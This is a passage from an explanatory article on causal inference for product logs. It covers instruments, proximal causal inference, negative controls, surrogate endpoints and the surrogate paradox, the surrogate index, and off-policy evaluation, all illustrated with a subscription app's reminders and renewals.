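Deriving the front-door formula takes a few such steps. Nothing confounds P with M, so rule 2 replaces do(P=p) with P=p in the first factor. Once we set M from outside, P no longer affects V, so rule 3 removes do(P=p) from the second factor. Adjusting for P then removes do(M=m), the last "do", so we can calculate the whole expression from the log.

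In 1995 Pearl did not know whether the three rules were enough to derive every identifiable effect. He and Ilya Shpitser proved in 2006 that they are. *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2012) gives an independent proof, based on an algorithm that divides the graph into groups of variables linked by hidden causes and calculates each group's contribution where possible. The algorithm returns a formula for the effect in terms of observable probabilities, and fails only when the effect isn't identifiable from that graph, meaning no such formula exists. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) extends the result to effects within subgroups, such as the effect of reminders among frequent users.

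So once people agree on a graph, they have no reason to argue about whether a cleverer analysis could find the answer. But a single arrow in the graph can determine whether the effect can be calculated. Pearl describes farmers who fumigate their soil to kill eelworms and raise their oat yields. They choose which plots to treat based on how bad the eelworms were last year, but nobody recorded the numbers. Given counts of this year's eelworms before treatment, after treatment and at the end of the season, Pearl's graph gives a formula for the effect of fumigation on yields. If something unrecorded affected both the final count and the yield, there would be no formula.

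The completeness result assumes a single log in which all the recorded variables appear together. Companies often have separate tables that they cannot join. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, prove that completeness fails in that situation. They give a graph with four recorded variables, along with three tables that each cover only two of them. The tables uniquely determine the joint distribution of another pair, but the do-calculus cannot derive it.

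The algorithm fails for reminders and renewals when keenness is not recorded. To get an answer anyway, the manager has to assume something that an ordinary causal graph does not express.

### Instruments and natural experiments

One option is to look for something that pushed the proxy from outside. An *instrument* is a variable that changes the proxy, shares no hidden causes with the target, and affects the target only through the proxy. Suppose the app showed the banner promoting reminders to a random half of its users. Without the banner, 50% had reminders on and 50% renewed. With it, 70% had reminders on and 52% renewed. The *Wald ratio* divides the change in the target by the change in the proxy:

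(0.52 − 0.50) / (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.1

For every 100 users, the banner led 20 to switch reminders on and brought two extra renewals. Reminders therefore raised the renewal rate by 10 percentage points among those 20, while the raw comparison gave an estimate of 60 points.

Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020) point out in *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* that an instrument's three core conditions do not identify the effect by themselves. A fourth condition is needed, and a common choice is *monotonicity*, which here means that the banner never made anyone switch reminders off. The ratio is then the average effect among people who switched reminders on because of the banner, which economists call a local average treatment effect. It doesn't cover the half who would have had reminders anyway or the 30% who ignored the banner.

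The manager's plan to switch reminders on for everybody would reach the 30% who ignored the banner. Suppose 48% of all the users who saw the banner had reminders on and renewed. With reminders on, that 30% could add anywhere from 0 to 30 percentage points, so the renewal rate under the plan would be between 48% and 78%. This range is narrower than the 40% to 90% from the log without the banner, but it still includes today's 50%, so the plan could raise or lower renewals. Assuming that reminders affect everyone equally would settle which it does, but the people who ignored the banner may be the ones who find reminders annoying.

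The log can sometimes show that an instrument is invalid. If the banner is a valid instrument, people who would have reminders on and renew without seeing it should still do so when they see it. If the share of users who have reminders on and renew is lower with the banner, then the banner either drove some people away directly or made some of them switch reminders off. An instrument that passes this test may still violate the assumptions.

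The manager doesn't need the ratio to decide whether to show the banner, because the experiment already shows that the banner raises renewals by two points.

Old logs often contain pushes that nobody planned as experiments:

- **Outages.** If the notification server failed one Tuesday morning, users whose reminders were due then missed them by accident. Comparing them with users whose reminders were due that afternoon gives the effect of missing one reminder, as long as the failure didn't also break the payment page.
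- **Thresholds.** If the app switches reminders on for everyone who opens it at least ten times in the first month, users with nine and ten openings should be nearly alike. A jump in renewals between them suggests an effect, though only for people near the threshold. A jump in their age or country would suggest that something else changes there too.
- **Policy changes.** Suppose reminders become the default in Canada but not in the United States. If Canadian renewals rise from 50% to 54% and American ones from 50% to 51%, the analyst credits the new default with three points. This assumes that the two countries would otherwise have moved in parallel, which earlier years can make more or less plausible but cannot prove.
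- **Several environments.** Suppose an otherwise identical version of the app in another country always had reminders on. If its users were similar too, model A would predict a renewal rate of 80% there, model B 50% and model C 40%. A second log could therefore distinguish three models that the first one could not.

A policy change often combines several changes. When Lyft guaranteed its drivers a minimum share of what riders pay, starting in its more urban markets in February 2024, it also began showing them more about their earnings on each ride. The staggered start may show the combined effect, but it can't separate the effect of the guarantee from that of the added information. Medical researchers look for similar natural experiments in inherited genes.

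### Two noisy traces of a hidden cause

Sometimes no outside influence changed the proxy, but the log records variables related to the hidden cause. *Proximal causal inference* uses two such variables, which the literature also calls proxies, although nobody is optimizing them. The first, Z, may affect the action, but may affect the target only through the action. The second, W, may affect the target, but neither the action nor Z may affect W. Apart from these permitted links, Z and W must be related to the action and the target only through the hidden cause.

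Go back to model B with keenness unrecorded. Let Z be whether someone watched the welcome video and W whether they bought a printed guide at sign-up. Each matches keenness for 80% of users, and the errors are independent. The log then looks like this:

| Users | Bought the guide | Renewed |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders on, watched the video | 76% | 94% |
| Reminders on, skipped it | 50% | 50% |
| Reminders off, watched the video | 50% | 50% |
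| Reminders off, skipped it | 24% | 6% |

Treating the stand-ins as ordinary control variables leaves much of the confounding in place. The true effect is zero, but adjusting for the guide alone reduces the 60-point gap to 44 points, and adjusting for both the guide and the video reduces it to 32.

Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, derived a formula that removes all of it. For yes/no variables, it takes a weighted average of the renewal rates of watchers and skippers with the same reminder setting:

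Pr(V=1 | do(P=p)) = a × Pr(V=1 | Z=1, P=p) + (1 − a) × Pr(V=1 | Z=0, P=p)

a = [Pr(W=1) − Pr(W=1 | Z=0, P=p)] / [Pr(W=1 | Z=1, P=p) − Pr(W=1 | Z=0, P=p)]

The weight a makes the share of guide buyers in the mixture equal to the share among all users, which is 50%. Since buying the guide depends only on keenness, the mixture also has the right share of keen users. Among people with reminders, the skippers already match, so a = 0 and the formula gives 50%. Among people without reminders, the watchers match, so a = 1 and the formula again gives 50%. The estimated effect is therefore zero, which is correct.

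The general version relies on a *bridge function*, h(w, p), which assigns each user a score based on W and the action. The score must reproduce the average target in every group defined by Z and the action:

E[V | Z=z, P=p] = Σ_w h(w, p) × Pr(W=w | Z=z, P=p), for every z

In the example, h is 4/3 for people who bought the guide and −1/3 for the rest, whatever their reminder setting. These scores are not probabilities, but they have the right averages in all four groups. The average score across all users, Σ_w h(w, p) × Pr(W=w), is then the renewal rate under do(P=p), which is again 50%.

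The method requires *completeness*, meaning that the stand-ins vary enough for every difference in the hidden cause to leave some trace in them. This is unrelated to the completeness of the do-calculus. Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (2020) that, for categorical variables, each stand-in needs at least as many categories as the hidden cause. If users were keen, lukewarm or indifferent, two yes/no columns would not be enough. In the yes/no case, the stand-ins must be correlated among users with the same reminder setting, and the log can show whether they are. It cannot show how many levels keenness has, or whether the video affects renewals by some other route.

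Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues consider these assumptions easier to reason about than unconfoundedness. In their example, doctors decide whether to start HIV treatment partly from a blood-cell count, which is a noisy measure of the state of the patient's immune system and probably does not itself cause the disease to progress. An analyst would be wrong to treat the count as a complete record of the patient's condition, but may be right to treat it as an imperfect sign of that condition. Timing can also help, because a treatment cannot affect something recorded before it.

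Weak stand-ins make the estimate unstable. If the guide matched keenness for only 55% of users, the two scores would have to differ by 10, so a one-point error in the share of guide buyers could move the estimated renewal rate by ten points. Where completeness is doubtful, *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables* (2023) derives bounds instead of a single estimate. *The Proximal ID Algorithm* (2021) adds stand-ins to the general identification procedure for causal graphs, and *Proximal Inference for Indirect and Intervening Effects in Population Interventions* (2025) uses them to correct front-door analyses when the mediator is confounded.

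Either stand-in can also serve as a simple check for confounding. A *negative control outcome* is something the action cannot affect, and a *negative control exposure* is something that cannot affect the target. Guide purchases are a negative control outcome, because people bought the guide before they chose a setting. In the example, 68% of users with reminders had bought it, compared with 32% of those without. Reminders can't have caused that difference, so the two groups must have differed already.

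Shi and colleagues describe a study of flu vaccination in elderly people. Even after the usual adjustments, vaccinated people had an 18% lower risk of being hospitalized with flu after the flu season and a 17% lower risk of being hospitalized with an injury, which flu vaccines don't prevent. The researchers concluded that vaccinated people look after their health differently from unvaccinated people, and that their adjustments had not captured this.

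A reassuring result is harder to interpret. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, point out that opposite biases can cancel out in the control, and that a small bias there may accompany a large one in the comparison of interest. An alarming result may also come from measurement error or from how people came to be included in the data, rather than from a hidden common cause. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, therefore advise researchers to decide in advance what they will count as a null result. They also describe using dozens of negative controls to estimate the typical size of the bias in a dataset, then widening or shifting the main result's uncertainty interval to match. This works only if the main comparison has the same kind of bias as the controls.

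### Where the graph comes from

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright summed up the requirement of all these methods as "no causes in, no causes out". Pearl agrees that his results rest on the assumptions in the graph and that observational studies usually cannot test them. He argues that any causal inference from observational data needs such assumptions, and that a graph at least makes them explicit enough for people to dispute.

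System designers often know how their logs were generated. An engineer can read the code that determined who got reminders, whereas a doctor may not be able to say why she chose a treatment. Every back-door path starts with an arrow into the proxy. If the code is the only thing that sets the proxy and the log contains all its inputs, adjusting for those inputs blocks every such path, so the engineer doesn't need a theory of why people renew. Access to the inputs would have helped the economists in the ride-sharing study, who had to approximate those of the matching algorithm with about 26 million indicator variables for places and times. Uber and Lyft could have looked them up.

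This reply is right about many automated decisions, but only if the log contains the inputs as they were at the time and no person or other program overrode the decision for unrecorded reasons. The code must also have treated similar users differently. A rule that always sends reminders to frequent users and never to anyone else leaves no overlap between users who got reminders and users who didn't, however well we understand the rule. Comparing users just above and below its threshold only tells us about users near the threshold.

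The bigger limit is that many proxies are things people do, such as clicking, rating or changing a setting. The code determines who sees a banner, so the log may show how the banner affects reminders and even renewals. But the log doesn't record why some people then switched reminders on and others didn't, so the designer is in much the same position as the doctor when judging how reminders affect renewals.

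## When an effect on the proxy carries over to the target

A two-week experiment can show how a redesign changes the use of reminders, but it ends long before yearly subscriptions come up for renewal. The manager then has a randomized estimate of the redesign's effect on the proxy, but only old logs to link the proxy to the target. Medical researchers, who developed most of the theory, call a proxy used in this way a *surrogate endpoint*. The same problem arises when schools judge smaller classes by test scores, or when developers use a language model's grade in place of a person's.

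### The surrogate paradox

Suppose that in another app, 40% of users have reminders on and renew, while 60% have them off and lapse. Proxy and target match perfectly in the log. The first group renews only if reminded, and the second group never renews, whatever the setting. A redesign then accidentally inverts everyone's switch:

| Users | Reminders, before and after | Renewal, before and after |
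|---|---|---|
| 40% who depend on reminders | On, then off | Yes, then no |
| 60% who never renew | Off, then on | No, then no |
| Everyone | 40%, then 60% | 40%, then 0% |

The redesign lowers renewals by 40 points, even though it affects them only through reminders and having reminders on never makes anyone lapse. An experiment that recorded only reminders would show a 20-point gain, and anyone who trusted the log would expect renewals to rise by the same amount.

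*Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) named this the surrogate paradox. *Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions* (Ju and Geng, 2010) attributes it to unobserved confounders. In this app, the confounder is the user's group, which determines both the original setting and the response to reminders.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* restates three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging the danger. One is whether the people whose proxy the action changes are different from the people whose target depends on the proxy, as they are in the redesign.

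The action might also harm the target directly. For example, a banner might remind some people to renew but annoy even more people into leaving.

VanderWeele also asks whether confounding might explain the association between proxy and target. Suppose half the users are keen, and 80% of keen users but only 20% of the others have reminders on. Among keen users, 90% renew without reminders and 80% renew with them. Among the others, 20% renew without reminders and 10% renew with them. Reminders therefore lower the renewal rate by ten percentage points in both groups, but the log shows that 66% of users with reminders renew, compared with 34% of users without them. An action that gives reminders to another 20% of users, and does nothing else, lowers the overall renewal rate by two points.

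The paradox has cost lives: *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recalls a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats and increased cardiac deaths.

### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a test for surrogates, which requires the target to be independent of the treatment among people with the same proxy value. Buyse (2008) gives a practical version with three parts: the treatment significantly affects the proxy, the proxy significantly affects the target, and the proxy "fully captures" the treatment's effect on the target.

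Researchers can check the criterion in a past experiment that recorded the action, the proxy and the target. The redesign would fail the criterion because, among users with reminders on, everyone renews under the old design and nobody does under the new one.

But an action can pass and still produce the paradox. Suppose the proxy is the number of sessions a week, and the chance of renewing depends on that number alone:

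| Sessions a week | Renewal rate | Users under the old design | Users under the new design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 10% |
| 3 | 70% | 10% | 45% |

The new design raises average sessions from 1.1 to 1.45 a week and lowers renewals from 57% to 46.5%. It drives many casual users away and turns others into enthusiasts, but the enthusiasts' extra sessions add little to their chance of renewing. Prentice's criterion holds exactly here, and there is no confounding.

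The criterion can also mislead when the proxy and target have hidden common causes. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that conditioning on a proxy is not equivalent to controlling it experimentally. In an experiment that randomizes the banner, some users turn reminders on only because they saw it. Among users with reminders on, those who saw the banner are therefore less keen on average than those who didn't, and may renew less often. The criterion then fails even if the banner affects renewals only through reminders. A direct benefit of the banner could also offset the difference in keenness, and the criterion would then hold even though part of the banner's effect bypasses the proxy.

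Chen and colleagues showed that stricter definitions don't remove the danger either. A *principal surrogate* requires that the treatment not affect the target in people whose proxy it wouldn't change. A *strong surrogate* requires that the treatment affect the target only through the proxy. The inverted switch satisfies both definitions, the first trivially because it changes everyone's proxy. *On the use of surrogate end points in randomized trials* argues that the fundamental problem is Prentice's criterion itself.

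### Conditions that exclude the paradox

Three conditions are together enough to guarantee that the action does not lower the target. Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*, restate them from earlier work in a paper on evaluating surrogates across several trials:

| Condition | What it requires | Data that can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Within each group of the experiment, people with a higher proxy tend to have a better target | An old log, for the group without the action, if the users are comparable |
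| Shift | For every threshold, the action leaves at least as many people above it on the proxy | The short experiment |
| Remainder | Among people with the same proxy value, those who received the action do at least as well on the target | An experiment that recorded the target |

We can see why these conditions suffice by changing the group that did not receive the action in two steps. First, we give it the other group's distribution of proxy values but keep its own renewal rate at each value. Its overall renewal rate can't fall, because the new distribution is shifted upwards and renewals rise with the proxy. Then we replace its renewal rate at each value with the other group's. By the remainder condition, the overall rate again can't fall, and it now equals that of the group that received the action.

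This argument needs the association condition only for the group without the action, which is the group an old log may resemble. The sessions example violates the shift condition, because the share of users with at least one session falls from 90% to 55%. The inverted switch violates the remainder condition.

The remainder condition can fail even without a direct harm, because it compares people who reach a proxy value with the action to people who reach the same value without it, and these may be different kinds of people. It is the hardest condition to check, because testing it requires the target data that the proxy was supposed to replace. A past experiment on a similar action can supply such data, but then the manager has to assume that the new action works the same way.

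*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers criteria for ruling out the surrogate paradox using only observed data. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, describe these criteria as sufficient and almost necessary, meaning that they rule out the paradox in nearly every case where observed data can. If the data don't meet the criteria, the paradox doesn't necessarily occur.

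Logs and an experiment may not show even whether the target rises or falls. The redesign lowered renewals by 40 points, but its log and experiment would look the same if it had instead switched reminders on for 20% of users, all of whom then renewed, and left everyone else alone. Renewals would then have risen by 20 points.

Suppose the manager also knows that the redesign affects renewals only through reminders and never switches anyone's reminders off. Then renewals can't fall. The 40% who had reminders keep them and still renew, and the 40% who still have none still lapse. Only the outcome for the 20% who gain reminders is uncertain, so between 40% and 60% of users renew. The two percentages alone can't show whether the redesign switched anyone's reminders off, but the manager could check by comparing each user's setting just before and just after it. That comparison would immediately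 reveal the inverted switch.

### The surrogate index

The manager in the sessions example went wrong partly by comparing average sessions, even though the second and third sessions in a week add much less to renewals than the first. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) replaces the raw proxy with a prediction of the target and explains when an effect on the prediction equals the effect on the target.

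Their setup has two datasets. The experiment records the action A, one or more short-term proxies P and background characteristics X, but not the target V. The log records P, X and V, but not the action. The derivation runs as follows:

1. In the log, estimate the average target among people with each combination of proxies and background, μ(p, x) = E[V | P=p, X=x]. This is the *surrogate index*.
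2. Assume *comparability*: people in the experiment with proxies p and background x would have the same average target as similar people in the log. The index can then fill in the target that the experiment lacks.
3. Assume *surrogacy*, which is Prentice's criterion given X. Among people with the same proxies and background, the action makes no further difference to the target, so E[V | P=p, X=x, A=a] = μ(p, x) for both groups in the experiment.
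4. Average the index over the proxy values that each group reached. This gives each group's average target at each x: E[V | A=a, X=x] = E[μ(P, x) | A=a, X=x].
5. Assume *unconfoundedness* in the experiment, so that the difference between the groups at each x is the effect of the action. Randomization guarantees this.

If the experiment is randomized, the result is simple:

Effect on V = E[μ(P, X) | A=1] − E[μ(P, X) | A=0]

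In the sessions example, the index is 20%, 60% or 70%, depending on the number of sessions. Averaging it over each design's users gives 57% and 46.5%, so the manager would correctly predict the fall.

With a linear index, you multiply the effect on each score by that score's coefficient and add the results. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by four points and reading scores by two. In old school records, with the other score held fixed, each extra point in maths predicts a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading predicts a rate 1 percentage point higher. The predicted effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

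Athey and colleagues tested the index on a randomized trial of a Californian job-training programme for welfare recipients. In Riverside, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They hid the long-term results for Riverside and built the index from 13,725 people at three other sites, ignoring who had received training there.

| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
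|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The early effect overstated the nine-year average because the gains faded. After six quarters, the index corrected for this, with a standard error of 0.6 points against 1.2 for the nine-year comparison. An estimate from the index can be more precise than one from the real outcome because it leaves out variation in later employment that the proxies can't predict.

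The test is encouraging but easier than most applications. The nine-year average includes the first six quarters, which account for about two of the 6.4 points, and the people at the other sites were also in a trial of the same programme. An analyst who stopped after one quarter would have predicted about a sixth of the true effect and had no long-term result to check it against. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several past studies.

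Technology companies also use surrogate indices. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) calls the approach widely adopted. However, practitioners interviewed for *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) sometimes used "surrogate index" to mean any function of short-term effects that they interpreted as a long-term effect.

### What breaks when an assumption fails

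If unconfoundedness fails, even the estimated effect on the proxies can be wrong.

Athey and colleagues derive formulas for the errors from the other two assumptions. They are simplest in an experiment that randomizes half its participants to the action. Among participants with proxy value p, let r be the share who received the action. Let D be the average target of those who received it minus that of those who did not, and let C be the average target of all of them minus that of people with the same proxy value in the log. The true effect minus the estimate is then the sum of two averages over all participants:

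- Failure of surrogacy: the average of 4 × D × r × (1 − r)
- Failure of comparability: the average of 4 × C × (r − 0.5)

We can check this with the inverted switch. Half the participants have reminders on, and 60% of those have the new design, so r = 0.6. Among people with reminders on, everyone renews under the old design and no one does under the new one, so D = −1. Across both designs in the experiment, 40% of people with reminders on renew, compared with 100% in the log, so C = −0.6. People with reminders off never renew in either dataset, so they contribute nothing. The surrogacy error is 0.5 × 4 × (−1) × 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.48, and the comparability error is 0.5 × 4 × (−0.6) × 0.1 = −0.12. Together they account for the whole 60-point gap between the predicted gain of 20 points and the true loss of 40.

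If comparability holds and the manager can argue that D is never more than five points in either direction, the error is at most five points. Without a limit on D, the data are compatible with an effect of any size if the target can take any value. If the target is yes/no, the data still restrict the effect to a range.

Comparability is doubtful whenever the new action is a different kind of action from those that produced the log. Athey and colleagues give advertisements as an example. Suppose that in a log of informative ads, one click in ten leads to a purchase. A clickbait ad that brings in 100 extra clicks would get credit for ten purchases, although the people who clicked had no interest in the product. Also recording how long they stay on the website would probably reduce the error, since most of them would leave quickly. Comparability also requires that the log contain people with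 every combination of proxies and background that occurs in the experiment.

Adding proxies makes surrogacy more plausible because they can capture more of the routes from action to target, but it doesn't necessarily deal with hidden common causes. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* explains that surrogacy can fail even when the short-term outcomes carry the action's entire effect on the target, because an unseen trait can affect both those outcomes and the target. A company could then see engagement rise while long-term retention falls.

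Athey and colleagues prove that the three assumptions together have no testable implications when no dataset contains both the action and the target. The job-training trial had both in one dataset, so the researchers could test surrogacy directly, and it clearly failed with three or fewer quarters of proxies. If only unconfoundedness holds, the method still gives a valid causal effect, but on the index rather than the target.

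### Combining a short experiment with a confounded long log

Sometimes the log does record the action. Suppose many users chose the redesign two years ago, and the log records how much each has used the app since. Keen users were more likely to choose the redesign, used the app more in the first months and still use it more today. Imbens, Kallus and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Causal Inference Under Persistent Confounding via Data Combination*, call this *persistent confounding* and show how a short randomized experiment can correct for it.

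The method divides the short-term outcomes into three groups by time, such as use in the first, second and third months (P1, P2 and P3). P1 must be independent of P3 and the target once keenness, recorded background, the action and P2 are held fixed. P1 and P3 can then serve as two noisy traces of keenness, like the video and the printed guide in proximal causal inference. That earlier method doesn't allow the action to affect both traces, but here the redesign may change use in every month. The experiment makes up for this by showing how the redesign changes the traces when keenness is the same on average in both groups.

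The method looks for a bridge function h that satisfies, in the log,

E[V | P1, P2, A] = E[h(P3, P2, A) | P1, P2, A]

The effect on the target is then the average of h among people who received the action in the experiment, minus its average among those who did not. Both steps also use background characteristics, which are left out here.

A linear example shows why this works. Suppose the redesign adds one hour of use in each of the three months, as does each unit of keenness. The target is use in the following year. It rises by one hour for each hour of use in the third month, by another hour because of the redesign itself, and by two hours for each unit of keenness. The redesign's true effect on the target is therefore two hours. If the people who chose the redesign were one unit keener on average than those who didn't, the gap between the two groups in the log is five hours.

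In this case h = 3 × P3 − A, where A is 1 for users with the redesign and 0 for others. An extra unit of keenness raises both h and the target by three hours. The analyst can find the coefficients 3 and −1 without observing keenness, because P1 and P2 carry information about it. In the experiment, the redesign raises P3 by one hour and h by 3 − 1 = 2, which is its true effect on the target.

The method assumes that keenness, recorded background and the short-term outcomes under each version of the app have the same distribution in the experiment and the log. It also assumes that P1 and P3 vary enough with keenness to reflect every difference in it (the completeness condition from proximal causal inference). This complicates the choice of P2, because a very detailed P2 may account for most of the variation in keenness and leave little for P1 and P3 to reflect.

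Imbens and colleagues also derive a version that reweights the log to resemble the experiment, and a combined estimator that is correct if either version is. They added realistic confounding to job-training data and found that their estimators had smaller errors than methods that ignore the confounding.

Unlike the surrogate index, this approach allows the action to affect the target directly. But it requires the long log to contain people who took the same action, so the approach can't evaluate a redesign that nobody has used. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) instead extends the surrogate index to cases with unobserved confounding.

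### Averages and individuals

A proxy can give the right answer about a treatment's average effect even when the treatment harms many people. In *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017) construct a case in which the treatment never worsens anyone's proxy, a better proxy never worsens anyone's target, and Prentice's criterion holds. The treatment improves the target by three percentage points on average but worsens it for 23.5% of people. Without further assumptions, the only kind of proxy they found to be safe from this is a yes/no proxy that carries the treatment's entire effect on the target.

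Even a perfect trial can't show who was harmed, because each person receives only one treatment. Suppose that both groups of a trial look like the first app's log: 40% have reminders and renew, 40% have neither, 10% have only reminders and 10% only renew. The action has no effect on either average. Two very different accounts fit:

- The action leaves the matching 80% alone. Among the rest, people who would have had only reminders now only renew, and the other way round.
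- The action leaves the mismatched 20% alone. Among the rest, people who would have had both now have neither, and the other way round.

Under the first account, everyone whose proxy rises has a target that falls. Under the second, the two always move together.

Liu and colleagues design a measure of surrogacy for this uncertainty. They look for a transformation g of the proxy such that the treatment's effect on each person's g approximates its effect on that person's target. If Δg and ΔV are these individual effects, the usefulness of g is

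E[(ΔV)²] − E[(ΔV − Δg)²] = 2 × E[Δg × ΔV] − E[(Δg)²]

The first expression is the reduction in squared error compared with ignoring the proxy. The second is positive only if the effects on g and on the target tend to go in the same direction. Earlier researchers usually calculated the second by assuming a convenient relationship between a person's outcomes with and without treatment. Liu and colleagues instead consider every relationship the analyst finds plausible and choose the g with the best worst case.

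Ignoring the proxy always scores zero, so the method can shrink g to zero when no other choice has a positive worst-case score. In the example above, it would give reminders no weight if the analyst's set were broad enough to include relationships close to both accounts. A positive worst-case score guarantees that the effects on g and on the target are positively aligned under every relationship in the set. A score of zero means only that the data can't guarantee this alignment. Because the method guards against the worst case, g may predict less well than a less cautious choice when the true relationship is favourable.

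The guarantee concerns individual effects, and Liu and colleagues note that it does not by itself rule out the ordinary surrogate paradox for averages. Their method also needs a randomized trial that recorded both proxy and target. They apply it to chronic kidney disease trials, using the change in kidney function after 18 months as a surrogate for the change after two years. The method can extend the result to a population with a different mix of background characteristics, if people with the same characteristics would respond to the same treatment in the same way.

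## One-step decisions: reweighting logs and bounding hidden confounding

The methods for judging surrogates rely on randomized trials. Many companies already have similar data without having planned a trial, because their software picks some actions partly at random and records what it did.

Suppose the app's software chooses which users see the banner promoting reminders. For each user, the log records the context x (the information the software had about the user), the action a that it took, the outcome y that followed, and ideally the propensity p(a|x), which is the probability of taking action a given x. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) study such data, called logged bandit data, in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*. The log shows what happened after the chosen action but not what would have happened under the alternatives. *Off-policy evaluation* uses data produced by one decision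 rule to estimate how well a new rule would do. In the simplest case, no decision affects later ones.

### Reweighting a log

Half of 1,000 users open the app frequently and half occasionally. The software showed the banner to frequent users with a probability of 80% and to occasional users with a probability of 20%:

| Users | Banner | Number | Renewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Shown | 400 | 240 (60%) |
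| Frequent | Not shown | 100 | 70 (70%) |
| Occasional | Shown | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Occasional | Not shown | 400 | 80 (20%) |

Of the users who saw the banner, 54% renewed, compared with 30% of the others. But the software mostly showed it to frequent users, who renew more often anyway.

*Inverse propensity scoring* corrects for this by weighting each user by one divided by the propensity. To predict renewals if everyone saw the banner, we keep only the users who saw it, and count each frequent user as 1/0.8 = 1.25 users and each occasional user as 1/0.2 = 5. The estimate is (240 × 1.25 + 30 × 5) / 1,000 = 45%. The estimate for showing the banner to nobody is also (70 × 5 + 80 × 1.25) / 1,000 = 45%, so the 24-point gap disappears. Showing it only to occasional users gives an estimate of (70 × 5 + 30 × 5) / 1,000 = 50%, compared with the 42% achieved by the old rule.

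In general, for a new rule π that picks the action π(x) in context x, the estimate from n records is

V_IPS = (1/n) × Σ y / p(a|x), summed over the records where a = π(x)

To see why this works, take the users with a given context x. The logged action agrees with the new rule with probability p(π(x)|x), and only then does a user contribute anything. The expected contribution is therefore

p(π(x)|x) × E[Y | X=x, A=π(x)] / p(π(x)|x) = E[Y | X=x, A=π(x)]

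The propensity cancels. If unconfoundedness holds, the remaining term is the average outcome these users would have had under the new rule, and averaging it over contexts gives the rule's value.

The *direct method* instead fits a model that predicts the outcome from the context and the action, then averages its predictions for the actions the new rule would take. Its estimates vary less, but any error in the model carries over to them. Dudík and colleagues point out that the model is fitted without regard to the new rule, so it may be accurate mainly for actions the new rule would rarely take.

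The *doubly robust estimator* combines the two methods. It starts with the model's prediction r(x, a) and uses the reweighted data to correct it:

V_DR = (1/n) × Σ { r(x, π(x)) + [y − r(x, a)] / p(a|x) if a = π(x) }

Suppose a crude model predicts a 54% chance of renewal for anyone who sees the banner. The direct method then estimates that 54% would renew if everyone saw it. Of the 400 frequent users who saw it, 240 renewed, 24 more than the model predicts. Of the 100 occasional users who saw it, 30 renewed, 24 fewer than the model predicts. After weighting, the correction is (24 × 1.25 − 24 × 5) / 1,000 = −9 points, which brings the estimate to the correct 45%.

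The estimator also works if the model is right and the propensities are wrong. If an analyst assumes every propensity was 50% but uses the correct renewal rates for each kind of user, the corrections are zero and the estimate is again 45%. If both the crude model and the wrong propensities are used, the estimate is 54%.

Dudík and colleagues prove that the bias is the average of the product of two errors: the model's error in predicting the outcome, and 1 minus the ratio of the true propensity to the assumed one. If the model is off by 10 points and the propensity error is 0.1, the bias is at most 1 point, compared with up to 10 for the direct method.

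The researchers tested the three estimators on nine public datasets for classification, the task of assigning the right label to each case. For each case, they hid the outcome of every label except one picked at random, then estimated a classifier's error rate from the remaining data. The direct method had by far the largest bias, and the doubly robust estimates varied less than those from inverse propensity scoring. The researchers knew every propensity exactly because they had set it themselves.

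### When the log contains an experiment

Software that randomizes its actions and records its propensities has in effect run an experiment, even if no one intended to. Among users with the same context, chance alone determined who saw the banner.

Confounding returns when people make the choice. In model B, where keenness drives both reminders and renewals, an analyst who cannot see keenness can get both the propensities and the logged renewal rates right and still get a doubly robust estimate of 80% for the renewal rate with reminders on for everyone. The true rate is 50%. Double robustness protects against a bad fit in one of the two models, but not against a confounder missing from the logs.

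Randomized software can have the same problem if the log leaves out one of its inputs. *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) starts from a public dataset of Yahoo! news recommendations. Yahoo! had reduced each user's 1,193 features to six numbers and released only those six. The paper examines which details a release must keep for outsiders to evaluate a given rule, assuming the old and new rules are both fully known.

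Their answer is that, for each action, the ratio of the new rule's probability of taking it to the old rule's must be the same for all the cases that the release groups together. For example, if the app's release drops the column that separates frequent from occasional users, it groups together people with ratios of 1.25 and 5. Even someone who knows both propensities can then conclude only that the renewal rate would be between 34% and 71% if everyone saw the banner. Adding each user's propensity to the release would fix this here.

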